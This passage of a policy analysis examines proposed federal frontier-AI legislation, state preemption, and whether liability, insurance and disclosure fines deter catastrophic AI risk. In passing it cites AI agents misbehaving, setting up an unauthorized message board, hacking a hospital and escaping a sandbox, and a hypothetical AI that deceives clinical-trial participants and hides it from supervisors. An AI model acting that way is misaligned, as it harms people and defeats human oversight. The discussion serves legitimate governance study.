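1. At least every six months, the verifier sends its findings and recommended fixes to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time.
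2. The company has 14 days to tell the verifier what it has done or intends to do about them.
3. The verifier has seven days to give its opinion on whether that is adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the findings, the company sends the Under Secretary a response that includes the verifier's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the findings.

The verifier judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. This is a real safety standard, which the state laws lack, but it may not be demanding. If a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the expected loss would be $100 million, so the model would pass if its expected benefits were $2 billion. The verifier would also have to put figures on both the benefits and the risk, with no past catastrophes to estimate from.

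The bill does not expressly require a company to make the recommended fixes. A company could meet its duty to reply by stating on time that it would do nothing. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on when "corrective action" is mandatory, but the bill does not make clear whether these would bind developers or only verifiers. Publicity would put some pressure on the company. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

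### The emergency order against an imminent catastrophic risk

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. Neither SB 53 nor the final RAISE Act gives any official this power. The steps are as follows:

1. **Preliminary determination.** The Secretary concludes that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. He must first give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
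2. **Provisional order.** The order takes effect when the company receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. He must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. **Final order.** If the Secretary makes a written finding based on stated facts, he can issue an order lasting 90 days. He can renew it, but each renewal needs a new finding.
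4. **Judicial review.** The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The judge can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful, but the order normally stays in force in the meantime.

If the company waited until day 10 to ask for a hearing and the Secretary took the full 30 days, he would have only five days left to issue a final order before the 45-day provisional order lapsed. The company has little recourse while the provisional order is in force, because courts may review it only on constitutional grounds.

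Violating an order could cost $10 million per day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to 10 years. An order would also apply to models that the company derived from the suspended one. It would not bind outsiders who had already downloaded a model's weights, so it would do little about an open model after release.

The Secretary's power depends heavily on the word "imminent", which the bill defines loosely. An imminent catastrophic risk is a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material *risk* of mass harm. Read literally, the definition covers a model that poses such a risk today, even if disaster is unlikely for years. A company would reply that Congress would not have added "imminent" to mean so little. Requiring the harm itself to be close is a more natural reading for an emergency power, but it would make the power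 harder to use. In early July, for example, OpenAI's agents were already misbehaving, but it would have been difficult to show that more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage was close at hand.

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress also passed the AI LEAD Act in its present form, the U.S. attorney general probably could not seek an injunction under that law for the same purpose, because its text does not refer to section 8. This limit on federal officials would not stop a state attorney general or an injured person from asking a court for an order.

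### What would happen to private suits

The FRONTIER Act does not itself give injured people a right to sue a developer. It also does not give developers immunity, and it preserves "generally applicable" state laws that do not target AI developers. Negligence and product liability laws apply to every industry, so the families of people killed in an attack could still sue under them.

A developer sued for failing to warn of a danger would have one serious argument. The bill overrides any state "requirement" that creates new duties to disclose information about catastrophic risk, and the developer could say that a verdict for failing to warn amounts to such a duty. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on extra state "requirements" for medical devices also blocked damages claims. The plaintiffs have the better argument, because the rule that manufacturers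 must warn of dangers does not target AI developers.

A state law that makes only AI developers liable would not count as generally applicable, but it would still avoid preemption if it did not concern transparency, audits or incident reports. California's section 1714.46, which stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, is an example. New York could perhaps also reinstate the ban on unreasonably dangerous releases it repealed in March, because a release ban is not a disclosure rule. Developers would argue that such a ban conflicts with the Secretary's emergency powers. The text seems to override the milder state laws while leaving room for this stricter one, which would be a strange choice for Congress.

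The bill would limit verifiers' liability. If a verifier carelessly approved weak safeguards and an attacker then used the model to kill 60 people, the families could sue the verifier only by proving willful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. People who had lost only property could not sue it at all. The immunity might attract firms to a new and risky business. It would also remove a strong reason for them to be thorough, although they could still lose their licenses.

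### A stricter California rule under a ceiling and under a floor

Suppose Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, and California then requires developers to report any theft of model weights to the state within 24 hours. A company discovers at 9 a.m. on a Monday that someone has copied its newest model.

The July text would create a ceiling, so California could not enforce its rule. The company would have until Thursday at 9 a.m. to report to the Under Secretary. California's attorney general could receive a copy if he had opted in, and he could sue under federal law if the company missed the deadline. But if the U.S. attorney general sued over the same violation, the state's suit would have to pause while the federal case continued.

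If the federal law set only a floor, California's rule would survive because it is stricter. The company would have to report to California by Tuesday and to the Under Secretary by Thursday.

Trahan now proposes a federal floor. On November 19, she released a section-by-section description of a revised bill that would preempt weaker state laws but preserve those "more protective" than the federal one. She has not released the revised text, so the test for "more protective" is unknown. The test matters for laws like SB 53, whose 15-day deadline is weaker than the federal one but whose ban on misleading statements is stronger. If courts compared each provision separately, the ban would survive but the deadline would be preempted. If they compared whole statutes, a judge would have to decide which law was more protective overall.

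The July text also leaves unclear whether it overrides existing state laws, because it applies to laws that impose "new" obligations. California could argue that SB 53 is not new. The July *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan undermines that argument by naming SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as targets. The summary is not law, but a court might consult it.

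A more practical problem, noted by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), is that the override would take effect immediately while the system of private verifiers would take years to build. If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, California would lose its power to enforce safety frameworks that day, but the federal duty to publish one would not begin until March 1, 2028. The Under Secretary would have until late August 2027 just to set up a way to receive incident reports. Congress could fix this with one sentence delaying the override until the federal duties begin.

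### The Senate talks and Anthropic's draft

Senators have been discussing a stronger duty than any in the FRONTIER Act, but it is publicly known only through press reports. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. The negotiators were Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, and they had published no text by mid-September.

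According to the aides, developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. This resembles SB 1047, but the report does not specify who would enforce the duty or whether victims could sue over a breach. A right to sue would make the duty more than a rule for regulators to enforce, since it could do for victims of catastrophes much of what the AI LEAD Act would do for people harmed by defective products.

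The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators disagreed over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. The bill would also override state AI laws, though it is impossible to tell how many without a text.

Anthropic circulated a draft in October under which only a federal judge could halt a model. The government would have to persuade the judge first, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary acts first and a judge reviews his decision later. Anthropic's approach protects better against a Secretary who wants to punish a company for political reasons or has misunderstood a test. It is slower, though judges can issue temporary orders within a day or so when the facts are clear. Cases are harder when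 the danger is plausible but unproven, and the outcome may then depend on which side has to persuade the judge.

Congress could combine the two approaches by letting the Secretary suspend a model for a few days and requiring a judge's approval for a longer suspension. The company would get a hearing much sooner than under the FRONTIER Act, and the government could still act in an emergency.

### One national rule or room for the states

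The industry mainly argues that companies cannot sensibly follow 50 sets of rules. Keith reported that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), said at a December 1 panel that inconsistent requirements burden small businesses most and could drive services out of some states. CCIA's chief economist estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, an estimate that depends on the association's own assumptions.

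These arguments are weak for frontier laws. The heaviest duties apply to a few companies with more than $500 million in revenue, not to small businesses, and the laws of California, New York and Illinois are similar enough that one framework can largely satisfy all three. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, and the FRONTIER Act would leave most of those alone.

A better argument for a national rule is that the harm would be national. A pathogen released in Ohio, which has no frontier law, would spread to other states. Only the federal government could require every developer in the country to accept the same emergency orders, and it has the classified knowledge needed to judge some weapons risks. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) also defended the June draft on the grounds that state attorneys general would help enforce the federal standard, so a passive Justice Department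 would not be a "single point of failure".

Utah's Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote HB 286, partly agrees. He told the same panel that the federal government should address catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep control of matters such as deepfakes and children's safety. But he called states "laboratories of democracy" and objected to the June draft's three-year freeze on their laws, because "three years is a lifetime in AI". His objection applies more strongly to the July bill, whose override never expires.

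The history of the bill supports the case for state authority. Congress took its definitions from California and its 72-hour deadline from New York, and required audits after Illinois had done so. A permanent federal ceiling would prevent states from closing the next gap they noticed, and Congress has been slow to pass anything itself. A federal floor would let states keep developing new rules while still protecting people in states with no frontier law. Developers might then face several deadlines for the same incident, but that is a modest burden for companies of this size.

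### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. They cite Politico's report that Trahan's new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. In September, before the election and Trahan's rewrite, he had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December.

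A Democratic majority makes a ceiling less likely, but it does not guarantee a floor. Senate Democrats would still need four Republican votes to reach the 60 normally required to end debate. Trump could veto the bill, and Democrats are well short of the two-thirds majority needed in each chamber to override him. He has spent a year trying to remove state AI laws, so he has little reason to sign a bill that protects the strictest of them unless he gets something in return. He might ask for the liability shield in his March framework.

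By the time sponsors can reintroduce their bills in January, the RAISE Act will already be in effect.

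## Whether the threat of damages restrains a developer that could cause a catastrophe

The FRONTIER Act would let people injured by an AI model continue to sue its developer under state law, and the AI LEAD Act would also give them a federal claim. Damages help survivors after a catastrophe, but they prevent one only if the prospect of paying makes developers more careful. In the 1980s, Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, began working out when that prospect is strong enough to do this. He wrote about drivers, chemical plants and nuclear power stations, but his reasoning applies to frontier AI with little change.

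### Four factors that favor lawsuits or regulation

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares liability and regulation on four points: who knows more about the danger, whether the party that causes harm can pay for it, whether anyone will sue, and what each method costs to run.

The best argument for lawsuits is that a developer knows more about its own models than the government does. When a company has that advantage, the government can let it choose its own precautions and make it pay for any harm. A frontier developer has the model's weights, the training data, the test results and the staff who built the system, while a regulator mostly sees what the developer sends. But the developer's advantage is smaller than a factory owner's, because no developer fully understands its own models. Governments also know more than developers about some dangers, such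 as past attempts by terrorists to make biological weapons.

The largest losses from a frontier model could exceed everything its developer owns, which favors regulation over liability because the developer could not pay the full damages. The chance that a developer would escape a suit also favors regulation. In *liability for accidents*, Shavell (2008) explains that lawsuits work well when victims can see how the harm came about. A family whose space heater caught fire knows what to blame, but the survivors of an epidemic may not know that it began with an attack, let alone which model the attacker consulted.

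It is less clear whether liability is cheaper than regulation. According to Shavell, several estimates put the legal and other costs of the liability system at a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. But those costs arise only after harm has occurred, whereas a regulator spends money every year. Shavell (2012) adds that courts can examine conduct in more detail than regulators do, because they examine it only in the few cases that end in harm. Liability saves the most in an industry with thousands of firms to inspect. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so regulating them costs little compared with the harm at stake.

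Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, concluded that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that using both is generally best. Regulators make mistakes because they lack information, and companies discount the threat of damages because they may not be sued or may be unable to pay.

### A worthwhile safeguard that damages do not induce

Suppose a developer's models have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected loss is the chance multiplied by the loss, or $1 billion a year. The developer could pay at most $100 billion before going bankrupt, so its expected damages are at most $100 million a year.

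The developer could halve the risk by adopting a safeguard that costs $300 million a year. The safeguard would reduce society's expected losses by $500 million a year but the developer's expected damages by only $50 million a year, so a developer that cared only about profit would not adopt it.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzed companies that can cause more harm than they can pay for. Let *x* be the cost of the care a company takes, *p(x)* the chance of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* the harm. The best *x* for society minimizes *x + p(x)h*. But a risk-neutral company under strict liability, with assets *y* smaller than *h*, will minimize *x + p(x)y*. Each reduction in the chance of an accident is worth less to the company than to society, so the company takes too little care, or none if its assets are low enough.

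The developer's incentive also depends on whether claimants can prove their case. The table shows how much the safeguard would save the developer each year in expected damages:

| Most the developer could pay | Claimants are certain to win | Claimants have a 50 percent chance | Claimants have a 10 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $5 million | $2.5 million | $0.5 million |
| $100 billion | $50 million | $25 million | $5 million |
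| $600 billion | $300 million | $150 million | $30 million |
| $1 trillion | $500 million | $250 million | $50 million |

The safeguard costs $300 million, so a developer certain to lose in court would buy it only if it had at least $600 billion at stake. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has a stock market value of more than $1 trillion. Even a developer that could pay the full $1 trillion would buy the safeguard only if claimants had at least a 60 percent chance of winning.

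Market value also overstates what victims could collect, because it depends largely on expected profits, which would fall sharply after the company caused a disaster. If a subsidiary built the model, its parent would normally risk only its investment in the subsidiary. And a disaster might destroy the company's value even without a lawsuit, because customers would leave or the government would shut the company down. The company would then already have $100 billion at stake, and the threat of damages would add little.

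Damages are more effective at inducing cheap precautions than expensive ones. The developer with $100 billion would spend $30 million on a safeguard that halved the risk, but it would resist delaying a profitable model for six months.

Raising damages does not further deter a developer that would lose everything it has to an ordinary award. Economists often recommend larger awards when a defendant might escape liability. If victims win only half the time, doubling the damages makes the expected payment equal the harm again, but only if the defendant can pay the doubled award.

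Shavell found that negligence gives a company with limited assets a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does. The safeguard halves the developer's expected damages under strict liability, but eliminates them under negligence if courts regard it as reasonable care, because a careful developer owes nothing. It therefore saves the developer $100 million instead of $50 million, and becomes worth buying once the developer has $300 billion at stake rather than $600 billion. Negligence has this advantage only if courts know which precautions to expect, which is difficult in a new field.

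Negligence also leaves the remaining risk with the public. After adopting the safeguard, the developer still creates an expected loss of $500 million a year but pays for none of it, so it may build more dangerous models than it should. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because the utility can lose only its $100 million.

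### Connecting a catastrophe to a developer

A claimant would often be unlikely to win. In many feared catastrophes, a criminal uses the model, and the developer can argue that the crime was an intervening cause, meaning a later event that breaks the legal connection between the developer's carelessness and the harm.

Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a crime by someone else does not release a careless person from liability if the likelihood of that crime is what made the conduct careless. A developer that leaves a model open to use by bioweapon makers is careless because someone might use it that way. Leading developers would also struggle to call such an attack unforeseeable because, as Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, they publicly pledged to reduce the risk of severe misuse.

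Courts are reluctant to make businesses answer for their customers' misconduct. For example, they have held that car dealers have no duty to check whether buyers have valid driver's licenses. Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, thinks developers should sometimes be liable for foreseeable misuse, but he considers it unclear how far ordinary negligence law makes them liable.

Claimants would also have to show that the model made a difference. Suppose an attack had a 20 percent chance of succeeding without the model's advice and a 30 percent chance with it. If the attack succeeded, there would be only a one in three chance that it would have failed without the advice, so the victims could not prove causation by a preponderance of the evidence. If the figures were 10 and 30 percent, the chance would be two in three, and the victims could prove it. A developer whose model made many attacks slightly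 more likely to succeed might therefore never pay for any of them. Causation would be harder still to prove if the attacker had used several companies' models, or had run a downloaded one that kept no record of the conversation.

A plaintiff would need evidence held by the developer to prove carelessness or a reasonable alternative design. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI laboratories reveal too little about their testing and safety measures for others to establish liability properly. Even with full access to that evidence, experts would have to show that a different model would have refused the attacker or that better monitoring would have caught him.

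Ramakrishnan proposes letting a jury infer that the developer was careless from a model's behavior alone if the model plainly malfunctioned, for example by doing something that would be a crime if a human did it. This would help victims of an agent that hacked a hospital on its own. It would do much less for victims of a terrorist who learned the necessary chemistry from a model, because the model would have worked as designed.

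Developers may not have to pay damages for some of the harm they cause. Negligence law rarely compensates people for purely financial harm, so a consumer defrauded by a carelessly built AI sales agent might have no remedy, according to Ramakrishnan. He would extend the developer's duty of care to cover such cases. Other harms are too diffuse for even that extension to cover. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) gives the example of a developer that publishes technical details that help slower rivals catch up, which leads the leading company to rush out an unsafe system. People harmed by that system could not realistically sue the developer that published the details.

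Weil also warns that courts may be unable to collect from a foreign developer with few assets in the country, and that governments are often immune from suit. In the worst case, a catastrophe could leave no working courts to hear a claim.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who analyzed the Hugging Face breach, nevertheless wants liability to be the main way of governing AI. In a talk announced by Harvard (2026), he proposed strict liability, insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for risks too large to insure.

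Weil's most original proposal in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* is to use punitive damages to charge developers before a catastrophe happens. He starts from the same difficulty that Shavell identified, that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which nobody could pay compensation. Under his proposal, if an AI system causes a modest harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a disaster, the court would add punitive damages for the disaster that did not happen.

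Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives an example. An AI system that runs a clinical trial deceives or coerces people into taking a risky drug, and hides this from its human supervisors:

1. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 in harm, so compensation comes to $10 million.
2. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected loss from that risk is $2 billion.
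3. The court divides the $2 billion among the participants, who each receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as their compensation.

Such an award would be hard to win under current law. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and Weil concedes that claimants could seldom prove either. State courts or legislatures could drop that requirement, but the Constitution would still limit the size of the award. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process. The punitive award in Weil's example is 200 times the compensation.

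Weil's supporters could cite *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), in which the Supreme Court upheld punitive damages more than 500 times the actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have caused a much larger loss. But that loss was likely if the scheme had succeeded, so a 1 in 500 chance of disaster is a weaker basis for punitive damages.

Jurors would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If they chose 0.02 percent instead of 0.2 percent, the award would fall from $2 billion to $200 million, and neither side could easily show which figure was right. Weil replies that regulators have to make similar estimates, at least implicitly, and before they have seen how a system fails. That is fair, but a regulator can require a sensible precaution without naming an exact probability, while a jury would need one to calculate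 damages.

The plan also depends on near misses being fairly common. In the earlier example, the developer creates an expected loss of $1 billion a year. If it loses a near-miss suit once every ten years on average, punitive damages must be $10 billion per suit to match that loss. If it loses one a century, the award must be $100 billion, the most the developer can pay. If near misses are rarer still, the developer cannot pay enough to cover the full risk. Weil accepts that his plan works poorly if near misses are unlikely to precede a catastrophe.

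A developer might also learn to prevent the small harms that warn of a catastrophe without preventing the catastrophe itself. For example, it could train agents not to deceive people in clinical trials without changing the tendency that made them deceptive. In a discussion of his research summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees that this is a danger. He would therefore set the highest punitive damages for the small harms whose prevention would most reduce the larger risk.

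The Hugging Face breach was a near miss of the kind Weil has in mind, but a court can award punitive damages only if someone sues, and Hugging Face did not seem inclined to.

### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

Courts already impose strict liability for some uncommon activities, such as blasting with dynamite, that can seriously harm others even when the people involved are careful. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, argues that frontier AI development belongs in this group. Very few companies train frontier models. A developer could object that hundreds of millions of people use AI, but training is the better comparison to blasting.

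Strict liability spares victims from having to prove carelessness, and it could also encourage safety research. A developer that follows established safety practices has little reason to look for better ones under a negligence rule. Strict liability makes it pay for harm that those practices fail to prevent, so it can save money by finding methods that work better.

Ramakrishnan thinks that strict liability for every misuse would go too far. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to hack and steals someone's cryptocurrency. Few people would want the developer to pay for the theft. Developers also cannot charge for all the good their models do, so making them pay for all the harm might discourage useful products. Weil replies that the government should subsidize those benefits directly instead of letting developers impose risks on others without paying for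 them.

A legislature could avoid most of this dispute by applying strict liability only to mass-casualty events and losses above a high threshold, which would exclude the programming tutor. Victims would not have to prove carelessness, but they would still have to trace the harm to a particular model. The judgment-proof problem would also remain, because the developer would be no better able to pay. When a developer cannot pay in full, strict liability can even weaken its incentive to adopt a known safeguard, as the comparison of $50 million with $100 million showed.

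### Compulsory insurance and the insurers' retreat

Insurance could directly address the risk that a developer cannot pay damages. Weil would require developers to insure their models before deploying them, with more coverage for more dangerous models. A developer that could not persuade an insurer to cover a model, or investors to set aside enough capital, could not deploy it. The insurer would in effect act as a private regulator with its own money at risk.

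If the developer in the example had to insure against the full $1 trillion loss, a premium equal to the expected loss would be $1 billion a year without the safeguard and $500 million with it. The safeguard would cost $300 million and save $500 million in premiums, so the developer would buy it.

This depends on the insurer knowing whether the safeguard works. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve incentives when insurers can observe how careful a company is and to weaken them when they can't. If the insurer charged $1 billion with or without the safeguard, the developer would save nothing by adopting it and would no longer fear losing its own $100 billion. An insurer can check whether a developer has installed a filter, but it is harder to judge whether managers would delay a launch when the safety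 team objects.

No insurer could pay $1 trillion, so real policies would be much smaller. If insurance added $50 billion to the developer's own $100 billion, the safeguard would save $75 million a year in expected damages and premiums, which is still only a quarter of what it costs.

Insurers have been moving away from covering even modest AI risks. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, wrote optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had sought regulators' permission to exclude AI-related claims, though AIG said it had no plans yet to use its exclusions. A month earlier, the newspaper had reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one source called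 that figure too high. Even $300 million would pay for 0.03 percent of a $1 trillion loss.

In 2025, some insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering losses from chatbots' mistakes. These losses are frequent and fairly small, so insurers can learn to price them. If a law required developers to carry cover for catastrophes, insurers might not sell it, and the law would in effect ban deployment. If lawmakers lowered the required amount until insurers were willing to sell the cover, the policy might be too small to change what developers do.

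Shavell considered several other remedies. The government could set a minimum level of assets for anyone engaging in a dangerous activity, though this would exclude small companies that could pay for the expected harm but not for the worst case. Courts could also make parent companies liable if they control the subsidiary and have money of their own. Criminal penalties don't depend on assets, since a bankrupt company's executive can still go to prison. The AI Agent Accountability Act therefore partly avoids the judgment-proof problem, but only for hacking.

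### The Price–Anderson model for nuclear accidents

Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in 1957, when it passed the Price–Anderson Act. The current Act requires the operator of a commercial reactor to buy private insurance. If an accident costs more than the policy covers, every reactor operator in the country contributes to a shared fund. The operators' combined liability is capped at roughly $16 billion, and Congress decides whether to provide compensation beyond that.

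Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, suggested the Act as a possible model for AI. Weil disagrees, arguing that a cap makes sense for compensating victims but not for making developers careful about the largest disasters.

The example supports Weil. If the law capped the developer's liability at $16 billion, its expected damages would be $16 million a year, and the safeguard would reduce them by $8 million, compared with $50 million without a cap. Nuclear operators have another reason to be careful, because a federal regulator licenses and inspects their reactors. Weil adds that engineers know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody knows how to guarantee the safety of increasingly capable AI systems.

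The nuclear industry's shared fund may still be worth copying. Each operator helps pay for the others' accidents, so each has a reason to want the others to be careful. If frontier developers had to contribute to a similar fund, they might share safety research and put pressure on a reckless competitor. It would be hard to make the fund large enough, because only a few frontier developers would share the cost, while the United States has more than 90 reactors.

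### The best case for lawsuits

Liability can be justified even if victims would not collect every dollar after a catastrophe. Weil argues that developers now keep much of the benefit of powerful models while other people bear most of the risk, and that damages correct this without an official having to predict how a model will fail. In early 2026, for example, a regulator might have thought to require tests of whether models could help make a virus, but not of whether agents would set up an unauthorized message board. A developer that expects to pay for any harm has a reason to look for both dangers.

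The threat of damages can also affect behavior before any court awards them. If a statute makes the rules clear in advance, developers can plan for the likely cost. Industry lawyers and insurers would probably press for precautions that no agency had yet considered.

The strongest argument that the threat of damages restrains such a developer relies on smaller harms. Suppose the $300 million safeguard is a monitoring system that also halves the ordinary harm from misbehaving agents, such as deleted files and stolen passwords, for which the developer pays $600 million a year in damages. The system would save $300 million on those claims and $50 million on catastrophic ones. The developer would now buy it, though only a small part of the savings would come from avoiding catastrophic judgments.

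Damages for small harms can help prevent catastrophes only if both kinds of harm have the same causes. Better monitoring of agents might prevent both, but a filter that stops a chatbot from encouraging self-harm does not stop a model from explaining how to spread a pathogen.

Chen and colleagues find the same limit in an economic model. In their model, making developers pay more than the actual harm in ordinary cases can discourage them from giving AI too much autonomy and leave society better off. But when developers must do research aimed specifically at extreme risks, liability cannot produce the best outcome, and regulation can do better.

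### Evidence from hospitals and roads

Studies of other fields suggest that tort law changes how careful people are, though not always for the better. Zabinski and Black, in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022), found that after five states capped some malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005, their hospitals gradually became less safe relative to hospitals in other states on most of the measures studied. Cohen and Dehejia, in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (2004), found that traffic deaths rose where no-fault laws reduced drivers' liability. More insurance also led to more deaths, which supports Shavell's concern that insurance can protect careless people from the cost of the harm they cause.

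There is also evidence that the threat of damages can lead to wasteful precautions. Kessler and McClellan, in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996), studied elderly patients with serious heart disease. After states limited malpractice liability, hospital spending on these patients fell by 5 to 9 percent, with no substantial increase in deaths or complications. This suggests that doctors had been ordering some treatment mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. AI developers might likewise spend money on long warnings and legal reviews that do little for safety.

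Hospitals and drivers cause many accidents, so insurers can set premiums from past claims and courts know roughly what careful behavior looks like. Hospitals and drivers can also usually pay for a typical accident. These studies are therefore better evidence for using lawsuits against the everyday harms of AI than for relying on lawsuits to prevent a single enormous loss.

In 2024, RAND, a policy research organization, published *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a guide for developers and policymakers to what such a loss could mean in court. The guide, which Ramakrishnan wrote with Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, covers both models that cause large-scale harm themselves and models that people use to cause it. It also considers how developers might reduce their exposure to liability. RAND's *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (2025)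 summarizes a later panel, whose participants treated courts as one of six tools, alongside measures such as industry-specific rules and safe harbors, which protect companies from some liability if they follow approved practices.

### Whether lawsuits discourage developers from looking for danger

A developer can reduce its legal exposure by making its models safer or by avoiding evidence that they are dangerous. Ramakrishnan considers the second option one of the most serious problems with relying on liability, because society depends on developers to discover the risks of their own models.

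Suppose a safety team wants to spend two months testing whether a new model could help a novice spread a virus. If the test finds a danger and the company releases the model anyway, the results will be the victims' best evidence after an attack. If the company never runs the test, its lawyers can say it did not know of the danger. A court might find that skipping the test was careless, but the victims would have to prove that a careful developer would have run it and that the results would have changed the decision to release. A company might reasonably prefer defending its failure to test to explaining why it released a model that its own tests had found dangerous.

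Strict liability would reduce this problem, because the developer would owe compensation whether or not it knew of the danger. But the test results could still help victims prove that the model contributed to the attack. Under current law, they could also support punitive damages by showing that the company knew of a risk and ignored it.

The prospect of a lawsuit can therefore give developers a reason not to acquire the knowledge that makes them better placed than regulators to choose precautions. Ramakrishnan would keep negligence claims, which he thinks can cover dangers that product liability misses, such as careless internal use and poor protection of a model's weights. But he concludes that new liability rules cannot fully solve the problem, and that government bodies or independent experts need the power to make sure developers investigate the risks.

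## How far disclosure and fines restrain a developer, and what they add to lawsuits

California's and New York's laws make large developers publish their plans and safety test results so that outsiders can press them to do better. Neither state can order a developer to run a safety test.

### From a published promise to safer conduct

Suppose a large frontier developer is about to test how well its agents can hack. A disclosure law makes that test safer only if each of these steps works:

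1. **Publication.** The company publishes a safety framework promising that staff will watch the test and stop it if an agent leaves its sandbox. It could instead promise "appropriate oversight", which commits it to very little.
2. **Judgment.** Someone outside the company works out what the promise means and whether the company is keeping it. Outsiders may have nothing to check it against, because summaries of the risks from internal use go to the state confidentially.
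3. **Pressure.** Customers, investors or the attorney general make the company pay for breaking the promise. They may not care enough, or the penalty may be too small.
4. **Change.** The company starts watching its tests. It could also respond by weakening the promise.

Economists have studied these steps in restaurants. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to post letter grades for hygiene. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), found that inspection scores rose and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20 percent. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), reexamined the admissions data and found no reduction that they could attribute to the grades.

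Even the favorable result depended on a letter grade that diners could read from the sidewalk and act on at once. Few of a developer's customers could judge a safety framework, and they have less reason to try. A diner avoids a dirty kitchen so that she doesn't get sick, but a company that buys an AI model loses little if a stranger uses the same model in an attack.

A court could also strike down the duty to publish. xAI has sued to block a different California law, AB 2013, which makes developers summarize their training data. According to Sokhansanj, xAI argues that the law violates the Fifth Amendment by forcing it to reveal trade secrets and the First Amendment by compelling speech. OpenAI and Anthropic posted their summaries instead of suing.

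SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets, which weakens the first argument. The second is harder to dismiss because in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined hate speech and disinformation. SB 53 requires companies to report on the dangers of their own technology, which is closer to an ordinary safety disclosure, but explaining how a company judges catastrophic risk involves opinion as well as fact.

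### What a $1 million penalty costs a developer

*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026) put Anthropic's revenue at more than $65 billion a year as of the end of July. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every eight minutes.

| Annual revenue | Time to earn $1 million (maximum in California, and in New York for a first violation) | Time to earn $3 million (maximum in New York for a later violation) |
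|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 17.5 hours | 2.2 days |
| $5 billion | 1 hour 45 minutes | 5 hours 15 minutes |
| $65 billion | 8 minutes | 24 minutes |

The fine is better compared with what a developer gains by breaking the law than with its revenue, because a developer may spend more than it earns. Suppose a new model would add 5 percent to the revenue of the company with $65 billion in annual revenue, and a test promised in its framework would delay the release by a week. The delay would cost about $62 million in sales. Even if the company were certain to be caught, it would make more money by skipping the test and paying the $1 million fine.

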